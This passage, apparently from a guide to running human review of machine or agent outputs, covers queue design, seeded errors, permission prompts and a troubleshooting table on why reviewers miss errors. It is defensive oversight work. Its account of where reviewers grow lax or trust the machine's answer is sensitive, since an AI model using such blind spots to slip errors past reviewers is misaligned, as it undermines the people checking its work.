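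Grouping similar items can reduce the time reviewers need to understand each one. If that time falls from 30 seconds to 15, the invented team's catch rate rises from 69% to 75%, and the team stops about 5 more errors a day. But a long group of almost entirely sound items could make reviewers stricter, and Becker and colleagues' results suggest that people who keep seeing one type of error may be slower to notice another. Short groups with a few seeded errors of different types would reduce both risks.

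Removing routine items from the queue gives reviewers more time for the rest. Coding tools do this when they let agents read files without asking. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 items are exact repeats or simple cases that a rule can check, and those 300 contain 2 errors. Removing them gives reviewers almost 2.6 minutes for each remaining item. Reviewers then catch 73 of the other 83 errors, which is more than the 67.4 they caught before, even if the rule misses both of its errors.

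This gain depends on reviewers using the extra time. In Yan's small test of permission prompts, people who saw fewer prompts did not block more of the actions that went too far. The operator should use seeded items to confirm that the catch rate has risen, and check a sample of the items removed from the queue.

### Choosing the first remedy

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so each row in the table includes a check.

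| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch fewer seeded errors on days with less time per item | Too little time | Remove routine items, then cap the workload | Compare catch rates under randomly assigned loads |
| Catch rate falls as a session goes on | Long session or fast pace | Add a break or change of task | Vary break times at random, with the same pace and mix of items |
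| Catch rate and false alarms both fall after the threshold drops | Stricter criterion because errors are rarer | Add a few realistic seeded errors and show reviewers the ones they miss | Measure catch rate and false alarms on ordinary items |
| Reviewers miss one type of error but catch others | That type is rare or needs special knowledge | Seed that type or send it to a specialist | Resubmit real errors of that type that escaped |
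| Reviewers approve long items within seconds | They stop searching early or trust the machine's answer | Have them mark the most doubtful part before they see the machine's answer | Place seeded errors near the end of items |
| Two reviewers miss the same errors | Shared blind spot | Replace one with a reviewer who has different knowledge or information | Have an expert examine a sample that both approved |
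| The oldest items wait longer each week | More items arrive than reviewers can handle | Raise the threshold or apply an overflow rule | Audit the items that no longer get a review |
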